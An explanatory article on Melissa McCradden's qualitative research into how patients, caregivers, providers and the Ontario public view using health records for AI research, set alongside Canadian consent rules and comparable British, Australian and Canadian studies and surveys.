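# Melissa McCradden's qualitative studies of patient and public views on health AI research

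## Why researchers ask the public about health data and AI

Melissa McCradden is a bioethicist who works on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals. Much of her research is in empirical bioethics, which uses evidence about what people think and experience to address moral questions. Since 2018 she and her colleagues have asked patients, caregivers, health care providers, members of the public and young people what they think of using health data for AI research. Their studies are mainly qualitative, meaning that the researchers analyse what people say in their own words to find the range of views and reasons, not how common each view is.

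McCradden has a doctorate in neuroscience from McMaster University and a master's degree in bioethics from the University of Toronto, according to the University of Adelaide's profile page, *APrf Melissa McCradden*. She held a fellowship in neurosurgery and injury prevention at Unity Health Toronto, the hospital network that includes St. Michael's Hospital, where she conducted the interviews published in 2020. She was a bioethicist at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto from 2019 to 2024, also directing its work on AI in medicine for the last two years. She is now AI director and deputy research director of the Women's and Children's Health Network in Adelaide, and a deputy director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning. She still sits on the SickKids research ethics board, the kind of committee that decides whether researchers may use patients' records without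 their consent.

### Why AI research needs so many records

Developers build most medical AI with machine learning. They give a program many past records, often including what later happened to each patient, and adjust its settings step by step until its predictions fit the data. They need many records because the events they want to predict are usually rare. If one patient in a hundred has a stroke in a given year, the records of 1,000 patients will include about ten strokes from that year, which is too few to tell a real warning sign from a coincidence.

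Actual projects are far larger. Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues (2025), in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, describe a British project to predict strokes from the electronic records of 118,736 patients. Another model, Foresight, was trained on data from 57 million people in England, as King's College London reported in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). After training, developers also need large amounts of data to evaluate a model and to monitor it once hospitals have adopted it, as Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*.

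Hospitals collect these records to care for patients. Training a model on them is a secondary use, meaning a use for some other purpose. Asking each patient for permission is the obvious way to make this use respectful, but it is often impractical at this scale. A clerk who spent five minutes on each of the 118,736 people in the stroke project would need almost 9,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, and some of those people will have moved or died. Asking can also distort the data. If older or sicker patients answer less often, a dataset limited to those who agreed will include too few of them.

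### When researchers may use records without consent

Section 29 of Ontario's *Personal Health Information Protection Act, 2004*, in the text current from January 2026, bars a hospital from collecting, using or disclosing personal health information without the person's consent unless another provision permits or requires it. Research is one of the exceptions. A hospital doing its own research needs a written plan and approval from a research ethics board. An outside researcher must also apply in writing and sign an agreement with the hospital about the security, use and return of the data.

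The board must consider whether the study could reasonably do without the personal information, whether the safeguards are adequate, how the public interest in the research compares with the public interest in privacy, and whether obtaining consent would be impractical. It has a good deal of discretion in weighing these factors. On the wording alone, it could approve a study even where asking patients was feasible, if the other considerations were strong enough. After approval, the researcher may use the data only for the approved plan, may not publish anything that could reasonably reveal who a patient is, and may not contact patients unless the hospital has first obtained their consent to be contacted.

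Marketing requires express consent, but the definition of "researcher" does not exclude companies. A researcher is a person who conducts research, and "person" includes a partnership, association or other entity.

Canada's national research ethics policy is stricter about consent. The federal research agencies brought in the current edition in January 2023 to replace the 2018 version, as the Panel on Research Ethics announced in *Introducing the Tri-Council Policy Statement* (2023). Under Article 5.5A of the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, researchers who want to make a secondary use of identifiable information without consent must satisfy the board on six points, and all six are compulsory:

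- the identifiable information is essential to the research;
- using it without consent is unlikely to harm the welfare of the people concerned;
- the researchers will protect privacy and safeguard the information;
- they will comply with any preferences that people are known to have expressed;
- seeking consent is impossible or impracticable;
- they have obtained any other permission they need.

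"Impracticable" here means hard enough to jeopardise the research, not merely inconvenient. The panel's examples are very large groups and people who are scattered, hard to trace or probably dead. A project covered by both the statute and the policy has to meet both, so researchers using identifiable data must fulfil a condition that an Ontario board would otherwise only have to weigh.

Deidentification means removing details that point to a person, such as name, birth date and health card number. Article 5.5B of the national policy exempts research that relies only on non-identifiable information from the consent requirement, though a board must still review it. Whether data are identifiable can depend on who is using them. If a hospital replaces names with code numbers and keeps a key that matches the two, the data are identifiable for a researcher who has access to the key, and Article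 5.5A applies. A board may treat the same data as non-identifiable for a researcher who has no access to the key.

Removing names may not be enough to deidentify data. Ontario's statutory definition of deidentification also requires removing any information that could foreseeably identify someone when combined with other information. A very rare diagnosis in a small town might identify a patient this way, and linking two anonymised data sets can also identify people. Ontario's privacy commissioner has expanded the office's 2016 deidentification guidance to 100 pages, Digital Watch reported in *Ontario updates deidentification guidelines for safer data use*.

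### Social licence

A study can follow all these rules and still anger the public. Scholars say such a study lacks a social licence, meaning public acceptance of a practice, which legal permission alone does not secure. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* traces the phrase to the American sociologist Everett Hughes, who used it in the 1950s for the approval that communities give to certain professions, and describes how it later became common in debates about mining. A mining company could hold every permit and still face protests and costly delays.

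*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) applied the idea of a social licence to health data to explain the failure of care.data, an English scheme to extract patients' records from general practices every month for planning, research and other purposes. A 2012 law had given a national body the power to obtain the records, and practices had to hand them over unless a patient opted out. But in February 2014, within weeks of the start of the information campaign, the health service suspended the scheme for six months because of strong public and professional concern.

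Carter and colleagues attribute the trouble partly to how the health service informed people. The leaflet went to households, not individuals, and could be mistaken for junk mail. It explained the benefits of sharing information but not the risks, and did not include an opt-out form. They also argue that the scheme went against patients' expectation that their family doctor would keep their information confidential, and that people could not be sure it served the public good. This interpretation draws on earlier social research and cannot show which of these three problems did the most damage. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had claimed strong public support for research on medical records and urged a less cautious approach, but people could support research in general without agreeing to this scheme.

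Foresight met similar resistance, although its developers used deidentified data. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, objected in an RCGP statement (2025) that the data were meant for Covid research. Pulse reported that NHS England had paused the project in *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*. Foresight is a less clear example than care.data because the doctors disputed whether the permission covered AI training.

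*Understanding health data social licence* (Burt, Miller and Flack, 2024) defines social licence as describing which uses of health data the public supports and under what conditions. No authority issues this licence, so the only way to learn its terms before a scheme collapses is to ask people. When a study involves especially sensitive information, Canada's ethics policy also lets a board require researchers to discuss it with people whose perspectives can help reveal its ethical implications. The Panel on Research Ethics adds that this discussion does not replace consent.

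### What earlier studies had found

By 2020 researchers had asked the public about health data many times. Aitken, de St. Jorre and colleagues (2016), in *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data for research*, screened 1,521 papers and combined the findings of 25 qualitative studies, including twelve British, seven American and three Canadian. They coded each study line by line, grouped the codes into themes and looked for agreement and conflict among them. The main finding was widespread but conditional support. In every study, approval depended on certain conditions being met. Participants tended to see medical research as a public good and unused data as a waste, and some were surprised that researchers did not already use records more.

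Participants set similar conditions for the use of health data across studies: confidentiality, safeguards against misuse, a legitimate purpose and, above all, some benefit to the public. Many wanted the data to be anonymous, though some of them doubted that anonymity was ever complete. Some participants would accept a risk of breaches if they valued the research enough.

People disagreed about consent, both between studies and within them. Some wanted researchers to ask first. Others came to accept an opt-out, or nonconsented use (using a person's data for research without asking that person), once they saw that asking might leave researchers with few or unrepresentative participants. Others would gladly have agreed but still wanted to be asked, as a courtesy, which is easy to miss with a yes-or-no question. People who trusted the organisation holding the data tended to want less control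 over the data.

Participants were most suspicious of companies because they assumed that profit was companies' main or only motive. Still, Aitken and colleagues found that participants could accept commercial involvement if public benefit came before profit, or if the money went back into public services, and some called it a necessary evil. *A review of attitudes towards the reuse of health data*, a later review of research in the European Union, similarly reports that attitudes were generally positive but depended on a belief that the use served the common good.

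The closest precedent for McCradden's work came from ICES, an Ontario research institute that holds linked health data on the province's population. In 2015 and 2017, its researchers ran eight focus groups with 65 members of the public in Toronto, Thunder Bay and Sudbury, and published the results in 2019. In a focus group, several people hold a guided discussion, and researchers analyze their exchanges as data. Participants saw health data as an asset that researchers should use, as long as privacy was protected and the public benefited. They were more negative about private companies, though divided. Some expected companies to put sales before public benefit, others thought companies would bring skills and new products, and several wanted something in return, such as cheaper drugs. They also disagreed about consent for deidentified data, much as people had in the earlier studies.

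The ICES researchers had not asked their participants about AI, and they named it as a subject for further study. The review by Aitken and colleagues could not fill this gap, because the studies that reported dates had collected their data between 1999 and 2013, and none of the review's seven themes concerns decisions made by machines. Conditional support for research may not extend to AI, even though the records, hospitals and privacy risks are largely the same. A person who lets researchers use their records to study the long-term safety of a drug has not said whether a program trained on those records should help decide who gets treatment. AI projects also often depend on companies, the partners that participants trusted least. Young people, who will live longest with the results, were scarce in the studies that Aitken and colleagues reviewed, a gap that McCradden's later research with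 10- to 17-year-olds addresses.

### What interviews and focus groups can show

Suppose a researcher asks ten patients at one clinic whether the hospital may train a model on their scans without asking them first. Seven agree and three object. One of the three fears that an employer will find out about an illness, another does not want a company to make money from the scans, and the third would have said yes but resents not being asked. The researcher has learned that patients have at least three different objections, which call for different remedies. Better security might satisfy the first patient but would not address the other two objections.

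The researcher cannot conclude that 70% of patients agree. The ten patients came from a single clinic, and people who accept an invitation to talk about research may well be friendlier to it than those who decline. Even if the ten had been a random sample of all patients, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 93%, by the usual 95% standard. Interviewing more people until saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new views, would not solve this problem. Saturation is a reason to think the list of views is fairly complete for people like those in the study, but it does not show how many people hold each view.

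Researchers need a survey of a representative sample to measure how common a view is. Heseltine-Carp and colleagues cite a UK government survey in which 20–40% of the public were sceptical of AI in health research. But survey respondents can usually choose only among the reasons that the designers thought to list, so the patient who wanted to be asked as a courtesy might simply have ticked "disagree".

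Participants in focus groups hear one another, so a remark about a hacked database can bring out worries that nobody would have raised alone, or a confident speaker can sway the others. This makes focus groups useful for seeing how people defend or revise their views, but unreliable for measuring how common those views are. The ICES researchers held two sessions in each place they visited each year, to reduce the risk that a few vocal people in one session would have too much influence on the results.

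## Interviews with meningioma patients, caregivers and providers

Between August 2018 and February 2019, McCradden and her colleague Ami Baba interviewed 30 people from a neurosurgical clinic at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about AI and research with health data. Eighteen were patients with meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. Seven were caregivers, meaning relatives or friends who had come to at least one appointment, and five were health care providers who looked after these patients. CMAJ Open published the study in 2020.

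The team invited patients one after another, as part of a larger study of quality of life with meningioma. One of the 19 patients declined, because she wanted to move on from anything to do with her disease. With so few refusals, the participants are less likely to have been unusually friendly to research compared with other patients at the clinic. The team found the providers by snowball sampling, in which each recruit suggests others.

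The patients were about 60 years old on average, and 16 of the 18 had a college or university education. None of the 30 participants had formal experience with AI. The five providers, in a broad sense of the word, were a neurosurgery resident, a nurse practitioner, a physiotherapist, a medical administrative assistant and an international medical graduate. All five were women, and two already collaborated with Michael Cusimano, the surgeon who led the project.

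The interviews took place in a private clinic room and lasted 15 to 45 minutes. Participants knew that the interviewers belonged to a group doing AI research. The journal has also posted McCradden, Baba and colleagues' original submission, *I have to believe that leaders in healthcare will make decisions*, with the full interview script. In it, they acknowledge that both interviewers had a generally positive view of AI. To limit its effect, the interviewers avoided expressing any view of AI and gave no feedback on the answers.

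The team used directed content analysis, sorting what people said under eight concepts they had taken from the literature beforehand: informed consent, privacy, confidentiality, responsibility, accountability, unintended harms, trust and public engagement. They coded answers to closed questions as yes, no, unsure or unknown, and noted the reasons. This method makes answers easy to compare and count, but analysts may overlook a concern that fits none of the eight concepts. The team stopped interviewing when they judged the level of saturation acceptable.

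### The three vignettes

The interviewers presented three vignettes, short invented stories that gave participants a concrete case to react to. In the first, a researcher called Jaimie wants to treat disease Z, which affects many people in the country of Atlantis. Databases there hold patients' medical records, scans and medication lists. The interviewer asked whether Jaimie should have to get every resident's permission to use this information, then varied the case. In one version, the database included no identifying information. In another, Atlantis had so many people that asking them all would seriously slow the research. In a third, a lethal disease had just broken out and researchers wanted the records of the sick immediately, without knowing what they might find.

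The team also asked participants whether Atlantans have a duty to take part in research, if only by letting researchers use their information, and whether children can consent to the use of their information. It did not report the answers about children.

In the second vignette, a computer goes through Jaimie's data and identifies a group of people, Profile X, who will not recover from disease Z whatever treatment they try. People with two other profiles can recover. The treatment programs have waiting lists of several months and consider using the profiles to decide who to admit. After participants said whether the programs should be allowed to do this, the interviewer revealed that there had been a mistake in the data collection and that many Profile X patients do respond to a particular treatment. Participants then said who was responsible and what should happen next.

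In the third vignette, Ali manages Knytes, a company that stores health information for researchers. The people in its database agreed that Knytes could give their data to researchers with government grants, but nobody asked them about other uses. Marcotier Health Corporation offers to buy some of the data to design a product for patients with disease A. Ali does not know what the product will be or whether it will work, but the money could fund more research. Later, Marcotier asks for identifiable data so it can contact these patients and try to sell them the product. Finally, participants had to imagine that any company could buy such information, including some that sell useless products for profit.

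The team invented these characters to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A patient may find it easier to say that Atlantans would object than to tell a hospital researcher "I object", but then it is less clear whose opinion the patient is giving.

Students, data scientists, clinicians and others tried out the script and commented on its neutrality, but McCradden and colleagues list no patients among them. The script has 17 main questions, and the average interview took about 15 minutes. If the interviewers asked all 17, participants had less than a minute for each, including the time spent hearing the stories.

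### Results in words and in percentages

In the published article, the researchers mostly describe their results with words such as "most" and "a minority". The submission gave percentages, which these words match only loosely.

| Opinion | Published article | Original submission |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers may use deidentified data without consent | "most" | 76% |
| Each person must consent | "half" | 50% |
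| A computer's output may decide who gets treatment | "a minority" | 27% |
| It is inappropriate to leave this decision to a computer | "half"; "a majority" in the abstract | 27%; 50% "resisted" the idea |
| Selling health data to companies should be prohibited | "most"; "almost all" in the abstract | 82%; 80% in the abstract |
| People have a duty to let researchers use their data | "a few" | 32% |

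"A few" participants, 32% in the submission, believed in a duty to contribute data, while "the few" who disagreed with a ban on selling data made up only 7%.

The percentages look more exact than they are. Neither 76% nor 82% matches a whole number of people out of 30, so some participants must have given no usable answer to these questions. The published article confirms that the number of responses varied. If 76% means 22 of 29 people, a 95% interval runs from about 58% to 88%, so support in the wider population could be anywhere from a modest majority to a very large one. The interval also doesn't account for the added uncertainty from all 29 people coming from one clinic.

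### Consent, deidentification and emergencies

Nearly all participants saw health data as valuable for improving treatment, but they disagreed about when researchers should have to ask for consent. The submission figures seem to conflict, with 50% saying that each person must consent and 76% accepting nonconsented use of deidentified data. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26% held both views.

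These answers are compatible because the interviewer changed the question. A participant could say that Jaimie must ask every resident, then decide that asking is unnecessary after hearing that the database includes no identifying information. The 50% figure would then reflect what people want by default, and the 76% figure what they accept once names and similar details are removed.

The order of the questions may have contributed to this result. The variations in the first vignette (no identifying details, too many people to ask, a deadly outbreak) all gave participants reasons to relax the consent requirement, and none gave them a reason to tighten it, such as a chance that someone could identify the patients.

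Participants may also have had a limited understanding of what deidentification involves. In the submission, McCradden and colleagues wrote that participants "referred to" removing the name, social insurance number, birth date, address or health card number. The published article adds that the interviewer had prompted them with these items, and that participants agreed with removing any or all of them. Removing all five may still not hide a patient's identity. The team warned in the submission that people accept deidentification uncritically and may trust it too much.

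Many participants who at first insisted on consent said they would accept a faster procedure, or none, in the outbreak scenario. According to the submission, only 15% wanted consent under all circumstances. Many still wanted researchers to tell the public about their work, for instance through social media, phone calls or text messages. The interviews took place a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, so participants were imagining an emergency that most had never experienced.

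### A computer that allocates treatment

In both versions of the paper, a minority of participants accepted allocation by computer. The only provider who accepted it compared it to the existing obligation not to offer treatments that are unlikely to help. Opponents appealed to fairness, asked for more research or pointed out that patients with the same disease differ. One patient might have agreed before the brain tumour, but now thought that "you can never underestimate the fight that belongs in a person".

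The number of people who opposed the idea is less clear. In the abstract they submitted, McCradden and colleagues wrote that a minority of patients and caregivers would allow a computer to allocate resources and that "an equal minority" thought it inappropriate. In the published abstract, they changed "an equal minority" to "a majority". The 50% of participants who "resisted" the idea do not account for the change. If all 30 participants answered, 15 resisted, including four providers. That leaves 11 of the 25 patients and caregivers, or 44%, which is less than a majority. The team may have recoded some answers between the two versions, but they do not mention this in the published article. The safest reading is that opponents outnumbered supporters and many people were undecided.

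The opponents may have been objecting to the denial of treatment rather than to the computer. The vignette combines a machine's prediction with a decision to turn sick people away. Someone who believes that "everyone deserves the chance to be treated", as one provider put it, would presumably object just as much if a committee of doctors drew up the list. To separate the two objections, the team could have told half the participants that doctors had identified Profile X and compared the answers.

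When participants learned of the mistake, many said they had expected it, and nearly all accepted that mistakes happen. Almost all wanted the researchers to disclose it and make amends by treating and compensating the patients whom the programs had turned away. Some favoured lawsuits, and one patient wanted to fire the researchers and hire new ones. The only person who opposed disclosure feared repercussions for the developers.

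Most participants blamed the people who developed the algorithm, although in the script the mistake occurred during data collection. A few blamed those who had entered the data, and one blamed whoever was in charge. Participants may have expected developers to check their data, or they may have thought of "the computer" as a single product with a single maker. The researchers do not mention anyone blaming the treatment programs, which had chosen to rely on the profiles.

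### Selling data

Participants came closest to consensus in opposing the sale of health data. The few who would allow it thought a useful product justified some loss of privacy. One patient explained why it is difficult to trust a buyer's intentions: "every company thinks they're honourable but it depends on your perspective". Whether or not they opposed sales, participants wanted a trusted institution to tell people openly how it would use their data.

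The 82% figure may overstate how many people wanted a ban. In the text of the submission, McCradden and colleagues give it as the share who thought selling health data to private companies should be "entirely prohibited", but in a table they give it as the share who opposed companies obtaining data "without individual consent". Someone who held only the second view would not object to a sale that patients had agreed to. The published article has the same ambiguity, but uses "most" instead of the number.

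The vignette makes it impossible to tell whether participants objected to commercial use itself or to the broken promise. The people in the Knytes database had agreed only to publicly funded research, so Ali would be breaking a promise by selling their data to Marcotier. Someone with no dislike of companies could object to that. Most participants said that the conditions of people's consent should be respected, and gave the difference between research and marketing as an example. A vignette in which the donors had agreed to commercial use would have shown how much opposition remained without the broken promise. The mixed or negative reactions to companies in the ICES focus groups suggest there would have been some.

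### Trust and duty

Patients and caregivers said they trusted health care institutions to handle data responsibly and follow the rules. Hospital researchers interviewed them in a hospital, after a member of their care team had introduced them, which may have encouraged polite answers. The patient whose words became the submission's title sounded less certain. This patient said that to have confidence in the system, "I have to believe" that its leaders act for the greater good, and then added "right?"

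Participants who trusted the hospital did not necessarily feel they had any influence over it. Most participants were unsure how they could have a say in medical research, and one patient said, "As a member of the public my opinion doesn't count."

McCradden and colleagues reported in the submission that 32% of participants said people have a duty to let health researchers use their data, and 32% said they do not. Nearly all the rest felt such a duty themselves but did not think everyone would agree, and wanted researchers to respect individual wishes. Together with the 32% who said people have this duty, they bring the share who felt some personal obligation to perhaps two-thirds.

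### Patients and providers compared

The providers largely agreed, while patients and caregivers had a wide range of views. None of the five providers thought it appropriate to sell health data, even if deidentified, because they saw this as contrary to the data holder's responsibilities. Four of the five rejected allocation by computer and wanted clinicians to make these decisions with patients.

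All five also saw health data as special. One called it a privilege to hear things that patients do not tell their families. Most patients and caregivers worried less about privacy, reasoning that people who use smartphones now know the consequences. However, most participants disliked the lack of openness about how others use their data.

One provider called patients a "vulnerable population" because they are eager to support anything that might help others with the same disease. The researchers thought the patients' and caregivers' repeated talk of finding a cure seemed to support this. But people who have had a brain tumour also have good reason to value research on the disease, and wanting a cure does not show that they misjudge the risks of sharing data.

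The researchers acknowledge that their five providers may not be representative. They add that the answers matched earlier work, and suggest that the providers' views on consent and data use may come more from their professional duties than from how the team chose its sample. That is plausible, but the five may also have agreed because they work with the same patients.

In a 2025 grounded theory study, which builds a theory from the interviews themselves, McCradden and other colleagues asked 16 participants, mostly paediatric clinicians, whether to take a hypothetical infant off a ventilator when a model predicted a 60% chance of success. Participants generally found the prediction legitimate, but nearly all decided to wait because they thought they could first do more to prepare the child. They treated the model's output as only one part of judging the patient's best interests.

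### What the team left vague

The researchers concluded that participants' views on using data for AI research were much like those in earlier studies of health data without AI. The vignettes made this result likely. The team told participants that the scenarios were examples of AI-enabled research, but in the first Jaimie just searches databases for information, and the third is about a sale. Only the second involves a machine that finds patterns, and the script calls it a "computer". McCradden and colleagues explain that they chose this word to avoid jargon while making clear that a machine, not a human clinician, would divide people into treated and untreated groups. The word kept the question simple for people new to AI, but participants had little reason to consider how AI might be different, such as a model that nobody can fully explain or one that works worse for some groups of patients.

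The researchers concede in the published article that they may have missed more detailed views by leaving the scenarios somewhat vague. They did so deliberately, because they wanted an initial glimpse of opinion and thought it premature to be highly specific when hospitals had not yet settled how they would use AI.

The researchers also warned that the findings may not apply widely, because their participants had so much contact with health care. The patients strongly supported research, whereas people who are vulnerable because of racism or poverty often distrust it, and AI may carry greater risks for them. The researchers recommended interviewing a more diverse group, as well as people who know more about AI.

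*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (2026) reports later interviews with neurosurgeons, caregivers and patients with an aggressive brain cancer. The researchers began by describing a real model that predicted prognosis from brain scans and other health data, such as age and tumour size, and said it was 90% accurate for life expectancy. Participants could consider whether 90% was good enough to guide an operation, whereas the Toronto participants heard only that the computer had found a group who would never recover, and then that it was wrong.

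## Focus groups with the Ontario public

McCradden next studied the general public in Ontario rather than the patients of one clinic. In October 2019, she and two colleagues, Sarker and Paprica, held six focus groups in Mississauga, a large city beside Toronto, and Sudbury, a mining city several hours' drive to the north. BMJ Open published the results a year later under the title *Conditionally positive*.

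Forty-one people aged 25 to 65 took part, in groups of about seven. Their median age was 40, and none was an expert in AI. The age range leaves out older people, who tend to need the most health care, and the youngest adults.

Each discussion began with AI in general and then moved to three scenarios describing research that a hospital or university might plausibly run. The team had written the scenarios in plain language, tested them and revised them. Unlike the interviews at St. Michael's, the focus groups discussed AI by name.

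The Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, funded the study and employed two of its three authors at the time. It benefits if the public accepts the use of health data for AI, which could have affected which projects the team chose as scenarios, how it described their risks, and whether its report emphasised participants' support or the conditions they set. Participants who knew who funded the study may also have been more polite. The team reported a good deal of hostility to AI, so it evidently did not suppress unwelcome remarks, but bias in the choice of scenarios would be harder to detect.

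### Suspicion of AI, support for the projects

*What the public hopes and fears about the use of AI* (Paprica and McCradden, 2020) reports that participants' views of AI in general were mixed but mostly negative. Several groups brought up malicious robots like the one in *The Terminator*. Some people believed that AI was already spying on them, because they had received advertisements for products they had mentioned only in private conversation. A few saw benefits, such as self-driving cars, but most of these people also worried about AI's effect on society. One person in Sudbury was excited by the possibilities but said AI is "always watching and listening".

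The same people reacted positively to all three research scenarios. They were most enthusiastic about an AI-based test that identifies where a cancer began, so that doctors can tailor the treatment. Some thought it could save lives. Most participants also supported the other two scenarios, which offered no lifesaving benefit. They liked the idea that AI could find things in large amounts of data that no team of people could find, analyse data in real time, and make recommendations to patients and health care providers.

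These reactions can be reconciled. Someone who hears "AI" with no further explanation has to think of an example, and most of those examples come from films and phones. A test for the origin of a cancer has little in common with either. A poll that asks only whether people like AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether they would accept a particular hospital project.

### Conditions and fears

Above all, participants wanted assurance that researchers would protect their privacy and be open about how they used the data. Several also wanted AI to support human decisions rather than make them. One person in Sudbury said, "the doctor uses the tool and the doctor makes the call".

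Participants feared that someone might sell data provided for one AI project or use it for a purpose they disagreed with. The patients who heard the sale-of-data vignette had raised a similar objection. Participants also worried that AI products would reduce human contact in health care, put people out of work, and make staff so reliant on computers that their skills would decline.

A hospital can address concerns about privacy, openness and resale by limiting access to records, publishing a list of projects and forbidding buyers or partners to pass data on. It has much less control over what happens to a trained model. It could license a model to another organisation without releasing any records, and that organisation might use it to replace staff. When people support a project on condition that no jobs are lost, the researchers requesting their data usually cannot promise to meet that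 condition.

### Whether the scenarios steered people

With a concrete scenario, people know what the data are for, who will use them and who might benefit. They can then respond to a specific proposal, which is also what a research ethics board has to judge. Paprica and McCradden add that the scenarios were deliberately written to include potentially contentious points, and participants did raise objections.

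But the choice of scenario shapes what people weigh. A cancer test that works is hard to oppose, and many research projects never produce one. The order of the discussion may also have raised support, since almost any medical project seems harmless compared with the killer robots participants had just discussed. Support might have been lower if the team had presented a model that missed cancers in some groups of patients, or a database that had already been hacked.

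The way researchers present a project can strongly favour approval, as in the stroke project described by Heseltine-Carp and colleagues. The researchers explained their own plan to predict strokes, including its safeguards, and then asked mostly yes-or-no questions about it. In their online survey, 60 of 61 people said it was an appropriate use of health service data. All 16 focus group participants found the data handling acceptable. When two of them objected to sharing data with companies, the researchers reassured them that this would not happen.

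Most participants had had a stroke or were close to someone who had, so their support may well have been sincere. But the researchers concede that they learned little about why anyone might object. The one survey respondent who answered "no" throughout gave no reason. Nobody raised job losses or the loss of human contact, as the Ontario groups had, but the researchers had not asked about them. McCradden's team gave participants more opportunity to express doubts by starting with AI in general and letting them discuss the scenarios with one another.

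### Harder scenarios in Britain

Kuo and colleagues also recruited 41 people and gave them three scenarios, but made these progressively less comfortable. They held eight 90-minute online focus groups between May and July 2024. In the first scenario, a university asked for limited, specific data for cancer research. The second was a request, during a mental health consultation, to share a much broader set of data with a research database. The third involved a parent consenting for a child, data going abroad and a commercial company.

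Participants were most comfortable with the cancer project, ambivalent about the database and most cautious about the last scenario, so a realistic scenario evidently doesn't guarantee approval. It is less clear which details mattered most, because several changed at once. For example, someone who disliked the last scenario might have accepted the company's involvement if the data had belonged to an adult and stayed in Britain.

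The British participants considered anonymisation essential but had more doubts about it than the Toronto patients. Some thought it was enough. Others said that rare conditions and linked data could still identify people, or worried that new technology might undo the protection in ten years. One asked, "how are we going to know it's been successfully redacted?" A minority saw an advantage in being identifiable, because researchers could then tell them about findings that concerned their own health.

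Participants were most suspicious of companies. "Illness is money for them", one said, and another suspected that a firm might present a project as a public good to collect data for its other businesses. Yet many accepted companies' involvement because companies have the money to get things done. "I don't have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit", one participant said. Participants were more relaxed about universities making a profit because they expected the money to support education and other public purposes.

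Before consenting, participants wanted clear information about each study, including what AI would add to it, who would see the data and how long researchers would keep them. Some wanted to choose which parts of their records to share and with whom. They suggested a cooling-off period and a right to withdraw later, and opposed asking people for consent during distressing appointments. They generally trusted clinicians more than researchers to ask, but many doubted that a doctor would understand the risks of AI well enough to explain them.

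These wishes are hard to reconcile with the opt-out system that the stroke project's participants accepted. Part of the difference may come from how each team framed the subject. The stroke researchers explained an opt-out system and asked whether it gave people enough opportunity to leave. Kuo and colleagues wrote scenarios about requests for consent, so their participants talked about how to ask properly. Neither group of participants had to choose between study-specific consent and a large, representative dataset, although some of the British participants recognised that AI may work better with more varied data.

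The recruits were unusual in other ways. Many came through a national registry of people willing to hear about research, their average age was almost 57, and 30 of the 41 (73%) had a chronic health condition. Kuo and colleagues think this may have made them more alert to the risk of being identified and discriminated against. One participant with bipolar disorder said the diagnosis had already been "used against" them. People who are often ill also have more health data at risk and more to gain from better treatment, so their views matter even if they are not typical.

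### What discussion does to people's views

In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) measured how opinions changed during the sessions, which the Ontario and British teams did not do. In June 2022 they held eight online dialogue groups with 47 Australians. Dialogue groups are a form of focus group designed to help people discuss moral judgements. The 12 participants with programming or computer science experience were put in separate groups so that they would not dominate the others.

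The moderators polled participants on their support for AI, gave everyday and medical examples of it, and asked them to explain their answers. Later the groups watched a video about an AI symptom checker. Most participants supported AI from the start. By the end, several had moved to "somewhat support", some from stronger support and others from opposition.

Participants moved toward "somewhat support" from both sides, which suggests that they took in each other's reasons. If information and discussion had only persuaded people to approve, the strongest supporters should not have become less supportive. The shift could also reflect conformity, since the moderators asked whether anyone wanted to change their answer after hearing the rest of the group, and "somewhat support" is a comfortable answer to give among strangers.

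The Australians discussed AI in treatment more than the use of data to build it, so their views are a better test of the Ontario condition about doctors than of the one about privacy. They wanted AI to give patients and doctors more information, such as a second opinion where specialists are scarce. Even the most enthusiastic did not want it to replace the judgement of health care workers. One imagined a machine telling a cancer patient that treatment was not worthwhile, and objected, "I don't want that decision made by a machine." This scenario is close to the Profile X vignette in the Toronto interviews, except that the participant came up with it.

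Participants with technical experience asked for stricter controls on data storage and sharing, and more openness about training data and accuracy. However, 89% of the sample had a degree, compared with 36% of Australians aged 15 to 74.

### How common these views are

Larger surveys can show how many people are willing to let researchers use their data for AI, though the answer depends heavily on the question. *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) analysed online responses from 6,904 Canadians aged 16 and over, collected in November and December 2023. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,518 UK adults in November 2022. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) used a polling company's survey of 2,093 UK adults from March 2026.

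| Survey | Use of health data that people were asked about | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 | AI research by scientists, with informed consent | 64.7% comfortable |
| Canada, 2023 | AI research using deidentified data, without explicit consent | 47.4% comfortable |
| UK, 2022 | Cancer AI developed by public bodies such as universities, using deidentified data | 84% agreed that they supported it |
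| UK, 2022 | Cancer AI developed by private companies, using deidentified data | 57% agreed that they supported it |
| UK, 2026 | Training AI tools that could benefit future patients, without identifying the person | 40% comfortable |
| UK, 2026 | Training the same tools, including data that could identify the person | 33% comfortable |

In the Canadian survey, deidentification did not make up for the lack of consent, although it had for most participants at St. Michael's. Even the 47.4% figure may be slightly high. Chandrasekaran excluded 3,226 people who had not answered all the AI questions, and the remaining sample contained too many men, who were more comfortable than women with this use.

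In the Canadian survey, people with more chronic conditions were slightly more comfortable with AI research on their data if they had consented, but there was no clear difference if they had not. This complicates the worry about chronic illness in Kuo and colleagues' British focus groups, because their participants may have been more favourable to consented research than the public is, as well as more alert to its risks.

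King's College London asked each half of its sample a different version of the question, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Promising not to identify people raised comfort by only seven percentage points. With about 1,050 people in each half, the true difference could plausibly be between 3 and 11 points. Many people may share the British participants' doubts about anonymisation, or they may object to the use for reasons unrelated to being identified.

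Most respondents to Lewis and colleagues' survey supported companies' use of their data, but support was 27 percentage points lower than for public bodies. Only 45% trusted companies not to use the data for other purposes, compared with 70% for public bodies. At least 12% of respondents must therefore have supported commercial use without expressing this trust. This fits the pragmatic attitude that Kuo and colleagues describe, and suggests that the Ontario participants' fear of reuse is common even among people who would share their data.

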